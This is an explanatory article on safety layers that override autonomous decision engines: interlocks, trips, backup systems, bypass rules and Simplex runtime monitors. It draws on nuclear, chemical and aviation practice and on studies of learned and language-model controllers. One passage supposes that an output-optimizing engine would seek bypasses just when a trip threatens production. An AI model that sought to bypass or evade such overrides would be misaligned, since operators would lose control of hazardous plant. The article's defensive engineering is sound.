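# Safety layers that override autonomous decision systems, and the common-mode failures that defeat them

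## What an overriding safety layer is

An overriding safety layer is equipment that monitors a hazardous process and takes control away from whoever or whatever is running it when the process gets too close to an accident. Nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and railways all have such layers. A nuclear reactor's shutdown system stops the chain reaction regardless of what the operators are doing, and on many railways a train that passes a red signal brakes automatically.

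For most of their history, these layers supervised people and fairly simple automatic regulators. They can also supervise a *decision engine*, the programmed or learned system that automatically chooses actions in normal operation. The layer is attractive because it can be much simpler than the engine. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a paper on learned controllers, describes the hope as separation, in which the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) rests on the gate that checks each action and not on the system that proposes it. Engineers could then retrain or replace the proposing system without arguing the case again. The protection depends largely on whether all the layers can fail at once, a question engineers faced long before learned controllers.

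### Control and protection

Engineers divide the equipment of a hazardous plant into control and protection. Control equipment handles normal operation, such as holding the temperature, keeping product flowing or running the train on schedule. Protection equipment is there only to prevent harm. It may do nothing for months, but when it acts, its commands override those of the control equipment.

In *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996), the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, limits how much the control and protection systems can depend on each other. If any single part of the control system fails, or any single part that the two systems share, what remains must still meet every reliability, redundancy and independence requirement for protection. The systems may share parts, but a reviewer can check each shared part by asking whether the rest would meet those requirements without it. In a draft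 update, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), NRC staff apply the same reasoning to data links, because a fault can travel along a link between systems that are otherwise separate.

A chemical reactor makes a convenient example. Picture a stirred steel vessel in which a reaction gives off heat, with cooling water running through a jacket around it. The hotter the mixture gets, the faster it reacts and the more heat it releases, so if the cooling falls short the temperature can run away and the pressure can burst the vessel. A decision engine sets the feed and the flow of cooling water, aiming for as much product as possible at around 80 °C. At 90 °C an alarm sounds and an operator can step in. At 100 °C an automatic trip shuts the feed valve and opens the cooling water fully, whatever the engine has commanded. If the pressure climbs regardless,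 a spring-loaded relief valve lifts and vents the vessel into a catch tank. (The temperatures are invented.)

These safeguards differ in authority. The alarm overrides nothing, since it works only if a person notices it, understands it and acts in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that predict their surroundings, makes the same point about learned controllers: an override needs a trusted backup and a condition for switching to it, and an alarm is neither. The trip overrides the engine by command. The relief valve has no command input, so the engine cannot send it anything.

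A *protection layer* is a safeguard that could prevent the accident on its own, and the alarm counts as one only together with its operator. A decision engine's *safety harness* is the set of layers around it that can block, change or replace its actions. AI engineers use "harness" to mean the software scaffold that lets a language model use tools, keep a memory and work through a task, but here it always means the protective layers. *RegenHarness* (2026) describes a software scaffold for robots, and its design keeps the scaffold separate from the safety layers. Interlocks and emergency stops stay "beneath and outside model authority", and the planning software can add a restriction but cannot remove one that a lower safety layer has imposed.

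Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a plant much like the example, except that its reactor needs heating rather than cooling. Eight ordinary controllers regulate it, a language model supervises them much as an operator would, and eleven interlocks protect it. Each command goes through a fixed sequence. In simplified notation, what reaches the plant is

F( S( A(u, a), q ), f )

which reads from the inside out. The ordinary controller issues a command u. A applies the language model's request a, S applies the interlocks q that are active at that moment, and F applies the equipment faults f. Because S comes after A, no request from the model can undo an active interlock, and the model has no means of changing a trip threshold either. But F comes after S. In one of the faults, a valve that vents hydrogen can open only a fifth of the way. The interlock then correctly demands a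 fully open valve and does not get one. A protection layer therefore has to include the metal that moves, and a reviewer who has checked only the logic has checked only part of it.

The same simulation shows why a plant needs control as well as protection. Interlocks are not designed to rescue production. With no language model intervening, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, at a cost of $399,000 relative to fault-free running under the benchmark's assumed prices. With a check on their proposed actions, three of the four language models cut the number of stops to between five and eight.

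### Safe states, demands and channels

When the trip acts, it drives the reactor towards a *safe state*, a condition the system can stay in without causing harm. For the cooled reactor, that means the feed is shut, the cooling water is fully on and the stirrer is turning. Shutting everything off would be unsafe, because without the water the heat would be trapped in the vessel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary defines a nuclear reactor's safe state as one in which the reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction and its basic safety functions can stay stable for a long time. It uses "controlled state" for a condition that only has to last until operators can reach the safe state.

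The right protective action depends on the physics of the process. In the heated reactor that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, the first high-pressure interlock cuts the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed running, because the feed and the reaction absorb heat. In the cooled reactor, the reaction releases heat and fresh feed sustains it, so copying the interlock logic from one reactor to the other would make matters worse.

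Protection should also fail safely. The NRC requires reactor protection to fail into a safe state, or another state the designers have shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or is disconnected. If the example reactor loses power, one spring closes the feed valve and another opens the water valve.

A *demand* is an occasion on which a layer has to act, such as when a cooling pump stops and the temperature reaches 100 °C. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the layer fails to act. A trip that fails once in a hundred demands has a pfd of 0.01. In *Control systems*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, uses this measure for layers that rarely face demands, and a failure rate per hour for those that work more or less continuously.

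The IAEA points out that a failure in idle backup equipment may stay hidden until the equipment is tested or needed in a real emergency. Such hidden failures account for much of a pfd. Suppose the trip develops a silent fault once in fifty years on average, and technicians test it once a year. They find the fault, on average, half a year after it appears. The trip is therefore unable to work for half a year in every fifty, or one percent of the time, which gives a pfd of 0.01. Monthly tests would bring the pfd below 0.001, provided they reveal the fault.

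A *channel* is one complete path from sensor to action: the thermometer, its wiring, the logic that compares the reading with 100 °C, and the feed valve. (The IAEA defines the term more narrowly, with a channel ending where its signal is combined with those from other channels.) *Redundancy* means having more channels than the job requires, so that one can fail without loss of protection. *Independence* means that the failure of one layer or channel does not make another more likely to fail.

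*Diversity* is deliberate difference in principle, design, software, equipment or maker. The trip depends on temperature, electricity and a program, while the relief valve depends on pressure and a spring. HSE recommends this kind of pairing and gives relief valves as an example of diverse technology. Diversity is one way to get independence, but does not guarantee it. A flood will disable two devices in the same basement even if they are different, but may not disable both of two identical devices in separate buildings.

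For learned controllers, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the fraction of critical hazards that have at least one barrier whose action does not rely on the learned policy. In the example, the trip and the relief valve both qualify for overheating, but an alarm that the decision engine generates would not. The measure is a useful first check on a design, but it scores a hazard the same whether its two barriers always fail together or fail independently.

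### Why engineers multiply, and when the product is wrong

Suppose the plant's owners will accept one unchecked runaway in ten thousand demands. Building a single trip that good is hard, and proving it is harder, since the proof would take tens of thousands of demands or a convincing substitute for them. Two ordinary layers look like a much cheaper way to get there. The chance that both fail is

P(trip fails) × P(relief valve fails, given that the trip has failed).

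If the two are independent, the second factor is the valve's own pfd. With 0.01 for each, the product is 0.0001, or one failure in ten thousand demands. A third independent layer with the same pfd would reduce that to one in a million. Engineers therefore combine several modest protections instead of trying to perfect one.

The pair's failure rate depends heavily on how often the valve fails given that the trip has failed. If the product is sticky, it can coat the thermometer, which then reads low, and also plug the inlet of the relief valve. Suppose this fouling accounts for one in ten of the trip's failures. Once the trip has failed, the valve then fails about eleven times in a hundred instead of once, and the pair fails about once in nine hundred demands. That is about eleven times the rate found by multiplying the two separate failure probabilities, although each layer still shows a failure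 probability of 0.01 when tested alone. Better parts hardly help, because fouling would still defeat the pair once in a thousand demands even if the valve had no other faults.

A shared part can also cause the dangerous condition that the layer is meant to handle. If the decision engine and the alarm read the same thermometer and it drifts low, the engine cuts the cooling while the alarm stays silent. In the simulation by Vyas and Mercangöz, one fault makes the ordinary control system's pressure gauge read 1.2 bar too low. Their interlocks use the true pressure and still act at 4.0 bar, but an interlock on the faulty gauge would not have acted until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar. The simulator provides the true pressure directly, whereas a real plant has to install a second set of gauges and protect them from whatever could make the first set fail.

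A safety layer must also act in time. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the underground experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, includes speed among the conditions for effective protection, because even a reliable, independent barrier is useless if it responds after the damage has become irreversible. In the reactor, the trip and the relief valve can both act too late even if they share no parts. This will happen if the designers based both on the same estimate of how fast the reaction can run away, and that estimate is too low.

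### Common cause and common mode

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components or layers from one shared cause. The sticky product, for example, causes two different failures, a thermometer that reads low and a valve that cannot vent. In a *common-mode failure*, several components fail in the same way at the same time. If the trip has three channels running the same program, and the program mishandles a particular sequence of temperature readings, all three channels will fail to respond when that sequence arrives.

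Software makes this second kind of failure much more likely. Copies of a mechanical part protect against wear because they seldom wear out on the same day. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, point out that identical programs with identical inputs give no such protection. According to the IAEA's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), these failures require a fault already present in several components and an event that triggers it. The failures count as concurrent if the second happens before anyone can repair the first. There is usually time for that repair with corrosion, but a shared programming error may cause failures only milliseconds apart.

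The terms "common-mode failure" and "common-cause failure" are used inconsistently. The IAEA's glossary treats common-mode failure as a type of common-cause failure, while McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe two categories that can overlap. Standards and regulators often use one term in place of the other. The NRC's 1993 policy on digital systems referred to common-mode failures. When its staff reworded parts of that policy in 2022, they wrote "common cause" instead, and the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in its letter on *SECY-22-0076* (2022), preferred that term as the broader one. Ashmore and colleagues observe that IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has "common cause" where they would write "common mode". The journal *Nuclear Safety* carried a *Technical Note* on the definition of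 common-cause failure, on the ground that no standard one exists. It is therefore worth checking what a specification's clause on "common-mode failure" covers, since it may mean only identical programs or may also include the flood and the sticky product.

### Failing to act, and acting for no reason

So far "failure" has meant that a layer does nothing on a demand. A layer can also fail by stepping in when nothing is wrong, which is called a *spurious override*. If the thermometer breaks and reads 150 °C, the trip shuts down a healthy reactor. The pfd does not count spurious overrides, so a trip that fired every hour would have an excellent pfd even though it kept the plant from producing anything. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore asks designers to report how often a robot falls back on its safety manoeuvres as well as how often it collides.

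With two redundant channels, reducing one kind of failure increases the other. Suppose the reactor has two independent trip channels, each of which misses one demand in a hundred and raises one false trip in ten years. If either channel can trip the reactor, a miss requires both to fail, which happens once in ten thousand demands, but false trips come every five years. If both must agree, false trips almost disappear, but the system misses about one demand in fifty, which is worse than a single channel. A common compromise is to use three channels and trip the reactor when any two agree. This system misses about three demands in ten thousand, and no single broken thermometer can shut down the plant. These figures again assume that the channels fail independently. If all three run the same faulty program, they make the same error and voting can't correct it.

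## Arranging the layers and deciding which may override which

Extra channels protect a layer against failures in its own parts, but designers must also decide which layer acts first, which command takes priority when two conflict, and whether a person may stop what a layer has started. The nuclear industry has written the most detailed answers to these questions.

### The layers of a nuclear plant

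Under the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), reviewers treat a plant's systems as successive layers, or *echelons of defence*, all of which would have to fail before the public suffered unacceptable harm. US practice recognises four. The control system keeps power, pressure and water level in their normal ranges. The reactor trip system stops the chain reaction by dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. The fuel still gives off heat after shutdown, at first about six or seven percent of full power, so the third echelon consists of engineered safety features, such as pumps that inject emergency cooling water and valves that seal the containment building. The fourth echelon consists of indications and manual controls, which let operators see what has happened and do by hand what the automatic systems have not done.

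A protection layer, in this sense, is a safeguard that can prevent the accident alone, and not every nuclear echelon can. If a large cooling pipe breaks, the remaining heat will melt the core even after a perfect trip unless the emergency pumps also work. An analyst who multiplied the two failure probabilities would be wrongly assuming that either the trip or the pumps would be enough.

Designers also limit the harm the first echelon can cause. The NRC criteria require the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the system that controls the chain reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. Some plants add interlocks at this level. The IAEA's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2018 survey of practice, gives the example of an interlock that stops anyone from connecting a high-pressure pipe to a low-pressure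 one. Where a single fault could trigger several wrong control actions at once, the IAEA suggests dividing the control system into segments to make that less likely.

A decision engine that runs a whole plant undoes the segmentation. In the chemical reactor example, one bad decision can raise the feed and cut the cooling water at the same time. The trip and the relief valve must be able to handle that combination unless fixed limits outside the engine prevent it.

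### From the sensor to the control rods

Pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, keep their cooling water liquid by holding it at high pressure. Suppose a leak makes that pressure fall. A typical plant has four pressure sensors for the low-pressure trip, each in a different *division*, a set of safety equipment with its own cabling and power supply. Electronics in each division compare the reading with a fixed set point and send a trip signal to the voting logic if the pressure is too low. When enough divisions send a signal, the logic cuts the current to the coils that hold the reactor trip breakers closed. The breakers open and cut power to the magnetic latches holding up the control rods, which fall into the core under their own weight within a few seconds. The rods also fall if the latches lose power for any other reason.

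The set point has to leave room for everything that happens between the reading and the end of the protective action. The IAEA method works backwards from a safety limit, and it also applies to the chemical reactor (with invented numbers again). Suppose the cooling can no longer outpace the reaction above 115 °C. The temperature could climb 8 °C while the valves move, so the trip must start by 107 °C. Errors in the thermometer and electronics could amount to 5 °C, which lowers the limit to 102 °C. Allowing another 2 °C for drift between tests gives a set point of 100 °C. If technicians test the trip and find that it acts only at 103 °C, they must treat the channel as out of service, although it still works. Anyone who wants to raise the set point to avoid lost production should be able to say which of these margins has become unnecessary.

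### Keeping the layers apart

The IAEA recommends using distance or barriers to separate safety equipment from ordinary equipment, and redundant divisions from each other, so that a single fire, flood or steam jet does not reach both sides. Electrical isolation, for instance with optical fibre or relays, stops a voltage surge in one system from damaging another. The isolating device counts as part of the system with the higher safety class, so the stricter design and maintenance rules apply to it.

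Complete separation is impractical in some places, such as the control room and the crowded space around the control rod drives. If an ordinary circuit has to run beside a safety circuit without adequate separation, designers assign it to that safety division, keep it as far from other equipment as they keep the division's own circuits, and check by analysis or testing whether it could do damage.

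Data links need similar care. Operators want to see safety readings on their ordinary screens, and a decision engine could use them too. The cleanest solution is a link that can carry data only out of the safety system. The IAEA describes one that connects only to a transmitter on the safety side and only to a receiver on the other, so no software error can send a message back. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Draft Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4* (2022), a letter to NRC management, recommended naming one-way hardware as an acceptable approach, and the NRC staff's 2025 draft cites it as one.

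The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2007) allows two-way links under conditions that the NRC moved into its permanent guidance in 2023. A separate processor handles the messages, so the processor that performs the safety function never waits for a reply and accepts no interruptions from outside its division. The two exchange data through a dedicated memory to which the safety processor has first access, and the receiving side uses only data in a predefined format. While a division is in service, a disconnected cable or a hardwired interlock, rather than a software lock, must prevent changes to its software.

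These conditions also exclude some useful features. Comparing sensors across divisions can reveal a drifting instrument, but the NRC wants that comparison done outside the safety system because it adds complexity and could let one division influence another. For the same reasons, diagnostics that help engineers understand the decision engine can run outside the safety harness on a copy of the data, where their faults cannot delay a trip.

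### Which command reaches the valve

The control system, the trip, a backup system and an operator may all send commands to the same valve. A *priority module* next to the valve's controls receives them and passes on the one that ranks highest. Under the NRC rules, a safety command that drives equipment to its safe state overrides every other command. A command that cancels the safe state ranks lower, even if it comes from safety equipment, because a failed safety computer could issue it by mistake.

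Since every command passes through the priority module, an error there could defeat all the layers that use the valve. The NRC therefore wants designers to test every possible combination of inputs. With eight on-off inputs and no memory, there are only 256 cases to test. If the module's response also depends on what happened earlier, the testers have to try every sequence too, or justify the ones they leave out. This is a strong reason to keep the module simple and leave tasks such as prediction and optimisation to other equipment.

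Some valves have no single safe state. The NRC's example is a valve where an auxiliary feedwater line passes through the containment wall. It must be open when the plant needs cooling water and closed when radioactive material has to be kept in. No general rule about digital equipment can determine which command takes priority, so the NRC leaves that decision to specialists in the plant's systems. Anyone building a harness for a decision engine should look for such equipment early, because "go to the safe state" doesn't specify which position the equipment should take.

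A protective action must also run to completion. Suppose the chemical reactor's trip released its valves as soon as the temperature fell back to 99 °C. The engine, still pursuing output, would reopen the feed, the temperature would rise and the trip would fire again. This cycle would repeat until something stuck. The IAEA recommends latching the action so that it continues after the condition that started it has gone. Resetting the latch should not reopen the feed valve; an operator has to do that as a separate, deliberate step. The NRC adds that nothing outside the module's own division may interrupt the action. The IAEA guidance makes an exception for devices that protect safety equipment from electrical damage, which may still act.

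### A second protection system

Divisions that run the same program can all fail together, so many nuclear plants also have a *diverse actuation system*. This system is built differently from the main protection system and can start the most important protective actions if the main system does not. It often covers only the more frequent initiating events, because a rare event is unlikely to coincide with a failure of the main system.

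The designs the IAEA describes differ widely. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland has a hardwired backup that uses the main system's sensors, while the backup in the American AP1000 design has its own. Flamanville 3 in France has no separate backup system and runs the backup functions on computers of a different make that were installed mainly for other purposes. Canada's CANDU reactors have two independent shutdown systems, either of which can shut down the reactor and keep it shut down in every accident the designers considered.

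There is no international consensus on how different a backup must be from the main system. A backup that shares the main system's sensors protects against an error in the main program, but both systems will miss an accident that the sensors don't detect. The IAEA therefore tells designers to define which failures the backup should handle before they choose what it may share. It also points out that a second system makes the plant more complicated and adds another source of spurious actions. For this reason, the backup's target for spurious actions may be as strict as the main system's, while its pfd target can be looser because it faces few demands.

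Designers set the backup system to act slightly later than the main one, which helps operators understand what is happening. At Flamanville 3 the backup's set points are higher for this reason. The chemical reactor's alarm, trip and relief valve also act in that order. If the relief valve opened first, it would vent the vessel's contents in upsets that the trip could have ended by closing a valve.

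The NRC wants the backup's signal to join the circuit downstream of the main digital system, at a priority module that does not depend on software prone to the same failure. Otherwise, the error that disabled the main system could also block the backup's signal.

Designers also have to decide which part to develop and check most rigorously. In nuclear plants, the backup may have a lower safety class than the main protection system. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe a similar allocation in aircraft, where the levels run from A, the most demanding, to E. If the two parts are sufficiently independent, aviation guidance allows level A for a primary function and level C for its backup. When the primary function uses machine learning, Fenn and colleagues suggest possibly reversing this and putting the backup at level A. But the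 primary function must still detect its own failure and hand over to the backup, and they found little evidence that learned components can do so. They also discuss using a separate level A monitor instead.

### Counting layers in a chemical plant

Chemical companies arrange their safeguards in a similar order: a process design that limits the hazard, ordinary control, alarms with operator action, automatic trips, relief devices, and finally containment walls and emergency services. To decide whether the safeguards are enough, they use *layer-of-protection analysis*. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, multiplies that frequency by the pfd of each qualifying safeguard, and compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate.

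Most of the skill lies in deciding which safeguards count as *independent protection layers*. Such a layer must be able to detect the problem and act in time to prevent the consequence by itself. It must not depend on whatever caused the demand or on any other layer in the same calculation. The plant must have evidence to support the layer's probability of failure on demand (pfd), and people must be able to test the layer and inspect the records.

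The reactor's safeguards can easily fail these tests. The alarm does not count if it relies on the faulty thermometer that caused the demand, or if the mixture heats from 90 °C to 100 °C before an operator could diagnose the problem and respond. The relief valve counts only if it is large enough for a runaway reaction, which can discharge a foaming mixture of liquid and gas that needs a much wider opening than gas alone. The catch tank does not count here because it does not prevent the vessel from bursting.

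Whether the trip works depends on what caused the demand. If the engine and the trip share a feed valve, the trip can still correct a bad command from the engine, but it cannot shut off the feed if that valve has stuck open. To claim credit for the trip in both cases, the designers need a second shut-off valve that only the trip controls.

Suppose now that every safeguard passes, and that the engine creates a dangerous rise in temperature 0.1 times a year, or once a decade.

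| Step | Pfd | Events per year that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The engine creates a demand | – | 0.1 |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Automatic trip | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

If the layers fail independently, the expected rate is one burst vessel per million years. The table also shows that, for this cause, the trip has to act about once a century and the relief valve about once in ten thousand years. These demands are too rare for the plant to measure either layer's pfd from them, so the figures have to come from tests and from experience with similar equipment elsewhere.

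The accident rate depends on the engine as much as on the safeguards. If engineers retrain the engine and the new version creates ten demands a year, the same harness allows one accident per ten thousand years. Even with a harness, engineers therefore have to show that each new version does not create demands more often than the analysis assumed. With operating experience alone, showing a rate below 0.1 a year with 95 percent confidence takes about thirty years without a demand at one reactor, or one year at thirty identical reactors running the same version under the same conditions.

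The multiplication also needs justification. The IAEA advises analysts not to multiply the failure probabilities of two nuclear systems unless the systems are diverse and meet its recommendations on separation, isolation, communication and resistance to shared conditions such as earthquakes and electromagnetic interference. Few people would apply all of these criteria to a chemical reactor's alarm and trip, but they are a good guide to what "independent" means. Shared causes can greatly raise the figure for this reactor, as the later estimate of joint failure shows.

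### Who may start, stop or bypass protection

Designers must also decide how much authority the layers have over people. Under the IAEA requirement, protection must prevent operator actions that would compromise it, but must not counteract correct operator actions during an accident. These aims conflict, so designers usually balance them by making protection easy for operators to start and hard for them to stop.

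The IAEA recommends that a manual command to start a safety action enter the circuit as close as practicable to the equipment it operates. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wants a manual way to start critical functions that does not depend on software. Countries differ on when an analyst may count the operator as a backup. The IAEA found that some accept manual action only if nobody needs to act within 30 minutes, others set the limit at 20 minutes, and some accept it without restriction.

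A *bypass* prevents a protective function from acting. Some bypasses are part of normal operation. For example, a nuclear plant starting up has a trip that limits power to a low level, and operators must bypass it to reach full power. Under the IAEA guidance, the control room must show that the bypass is active. If the conditions that justified it no longer hold, the protection system must automatically remove the bypass, return the plant to conditions that permit the bypass, or start the protective action.

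Maintenance bypasses are riskier than they look. With the chemical reactor's trip out of service, the accident frequency rises a hundredfold, from one in a million years to one in ten thousand, so less than four days of bypass adds as much risk as a year of normal operation. Well-run process plants therefore require a written permit from someone other than the operator who wants the bypass, with a time limit and a substitute precaution, such as a person stationed at the feed valve. The IAEA also recommends that no operator interface be able to suppress the safety function of more than one redundant division at a time.

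Under the NRC rules, a control station outside the safety system may bypass a safety function only if the affected division's own logic confirms that this is acceptable, and it may never suppress one. It may reset a completed safety action only if the safety system has enough information to establish that the action has achieved its purpose. If that takes human judgement, the reset must come from controls inside the safety division. A decision engine belongs in the same category. There is little reason to let it request a bypass at all, since an engine that optimizes for output would gain most from a bypass just when a trip was about to reduce production.

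Confirmation steps can catch an accidental command, but they don't help when the operator is sure of a wrong diagnosis. The NRC requires two operator actions, such as a click and then a "yes", before a workstation sends a command to plant equipment, but only to protect against stray commands. An earlier version of NASA's software requirements also called for at least two independent actions before an operator could override a safety-critical function.

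On 28 March 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal feedwater and tripped within seconds, as intended. A relief valve on the cooling circuit had opened and then stuck open, so water kept escaping. The control room light for that valve showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open, so it went out when the signal stopped, although the valve was still open. About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps.

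The operators, however, were watching the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the circuit's pressure. The level was rising because water was flowing up towards the open valve and steam was forming elsewhere in the circuit. Their training had stressed the danger of letting the tank fill completely, so within a few minutes they stopped one injection pump and cut back the flow from the other. Water kept escaping for more than two hours, until someone closed a second valve in the same line. About half the core melted. The presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages, the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident.

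The trip and the safety features had both worked, but the people in the last echelon then switched one of them off. Taking away their authority altogether would have been a poor remedy, since a person also closed the second valve and stopped the leak. The weak point was the condition for stopping the pumps, which depended on one misleading level reading. After the accident, US regulators told the operators of similar plants to keep the pumps running until, among other things, the cooling water was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. That measurement is a much better indicator of whether water still covers the core.

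### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about how far a machine should be able to overrule a trained person. In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail, so the makers can build in limits. On the Airbus A320 and its successors, the main limits are hard in normal operation, meaning the pilot cannot exceed them. A pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the steepest angle to the airflow that the computers allow to prevent a stall, or a load of 2.5 times gravity, whichever comes first. The aircraft will not bank beyond 67 degrees. On the Boeing 777, the corresponding limits are soft, meaning the pilot can exceed them by using more force. The control wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees of bank, and the control column grows heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall.

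The case for hard limits is strongest when the pilot has no time. A pilot who suddenly sees high ground can pull the stick all the way back at once, without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall, and the computers will hold the aircraft close to its best possible climb. When an A320 ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, these limits let the captain hold the stick fully back just before touchdown without risk of stalling.

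Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that the designers did not foresee. An airliner must withstand roughly 2.5 times gravity without lasting damage, and its structure must survive 50% more than that without breaking. A pilot about to hit a mountain would accept a bent wing to avoid it. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747, an older type without such computers, rolled over and dived about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around five times gravity and landed with a badly damaged tail. This accident alone can't settle whether soft or hard limits are better. Supporters of soft limits point to the recovery, while supporters of hard limits reply that a limit on bank might have prevented the roll.

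Hard limits also depend on good sensor readings, so they hold only in normal operation. When an Airbus loses reliable data, its computers drop some of the limits and give the pilots more direct control. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The computers dropped the stall protection, and the crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover. If a hard limit can disappear, crews need an unmistakable warning when it does and practice in flying without the limit.

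The case for soft limits is weaker for a decision engine than for a pilot. The best argument for them is that a pilot may see something the sensors do not, such as a mountain. An engine that gets all its information about the plant from instruments seldom has that advantage, and a stiffer control column has no effect on it. Its limits should therefore be hard, and only people should be able to override them, under the same rules as a bypass.

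## Fitting an override around an autonomous controller

A hard limit is useful only if something can take over when the decision engine reaches it. In the chemical reactor, two spring-loaded valves are enough. A car at speed or an aircraft in a dive needs a *backup controller* to keep steering, braking or flying until the machine reaches a safe state. The backup controller is simpler than the decision engine and better verified. A *monitor* triggers the switch to the backup controller.

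### The Simplex architecture

The standard arrangement of engine, monitor and backup controller is the *Simplex architecture*. It began as a way to upgrade control software. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues described how engineers could install a new controller while the system was running, and applied the method to a semiconductor manufacturing process that deposits thin films. Lui Sha, one of the inventors, set out the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

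*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, give it a time limit, and run a quick check that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

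A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore applies a weaker test. The monitor passes a command if the backup controller could still recover the system afterwards, even if the command looks odd or wasteful. Each control cycle runs as follows:

1. The engine proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts which states the system could reach before the next decision if it carried out the command.
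3. If the backup controller could keep the system safe from all of those states, the monitor passes the command on.
4. Otherwise the monitor discards the command and the backup controller takes over.

Sha adds conditions that have little to do with control theory. Faults in the engine must not corrupt the monitor or the backup controller, both must run on time, and the backup controller must work under every fault the designers have agreed to cover. An engine that ties up a shared processor can defeat the override even if it never issues a bad command.

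Sha's example of a system in service is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which airlines had flown for decades. To benefit from both, the aircraft should stay within the flight conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise while the normal software is flying it.

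### Where recovery is still possible

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between states that are allowed and states that are safe. If the rule is "do not touch the wall", a car two feet from the wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state, but not a safe one, because no brakes could stop it in time. A monitor that waits until the car is about to break the rule will act too late to prevent the crash.

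The *recoverable set* of a backup controller consists of the states from which that controller can keep the system out of harm for good. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R

Here s is the current state, β(s) is the backup controller's command in that state, and f gives the state that follows. If the system is in R and the backup controller is in charge, the next state is also in R. The same rule applies at every later step, so the system never leaves R.

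The recoverable set depends on both the machine and the backup controller. A backup controller that can only brake has a smaller set than one that can also swerve, so its monitor has to keep the engine further from obstacles. The largest set any controller could achieve with the machine's brakes and steering is called the *viability kernel*. Designers usually accept a smaller set, because a controller that used the whole kernel would often be too complicated to verify.

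### How early the monitor must act

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h). The backup controller brakes at b = 5 m/s². A total of τ = 0.4 s passes between the moment the sensors measure the distance and the moment the brakes bite, and during that time the engine may still accelerate at a = 2 m/s². The car then needs a distance of

d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

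The first two terms give the distance the car covers during the delay, 8 m at the original speed plus 0.16 m from the acceleration. By then it is doing 20.8 m/s, and braking from that speed takes another 43.3 m. The monitor must therefore act with about 51 m left.

Without the delay, the formula reduces to v²/2b, or 40 m. If the designers used that figure, the monitor would command braking 40 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 10.7 m/s (38 km/h). Travel at constant speed during the delay accounts for 8 m of the 11 m difference, and the engine's acceleration accounts for the rest.

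The assumption about the brakes matters even more. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car needs about 80 m to stop, so with a monitor set for 51 m it hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system responds, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. Designers should therefore calculate the recoverable set from the worst braking they intend to cover, and handle anything worse with another protection, such as a lower speed limit in the rain.

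### Switching to the backup controller

The original form of Simplex replaces the engine's command completely. This is the easiest method to understand and the most abrupt, since the car may accelerate at 52 m and brake fully at 51 m.

The designers must prove in advance that the backup controller keeps the system safe from every state in the recoverable set, and that the monitor always switches to the backup before the system leaves that set. Phan and colleagues describe several ways to build the monitor's test. One is to shrink the recoverable set by the greatest distance the system could move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the state is outside the smaller set. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate one step if the system is fully predictable, or, if it isn't, compute every state the system might reach in one step and check that all of them are recoverable.

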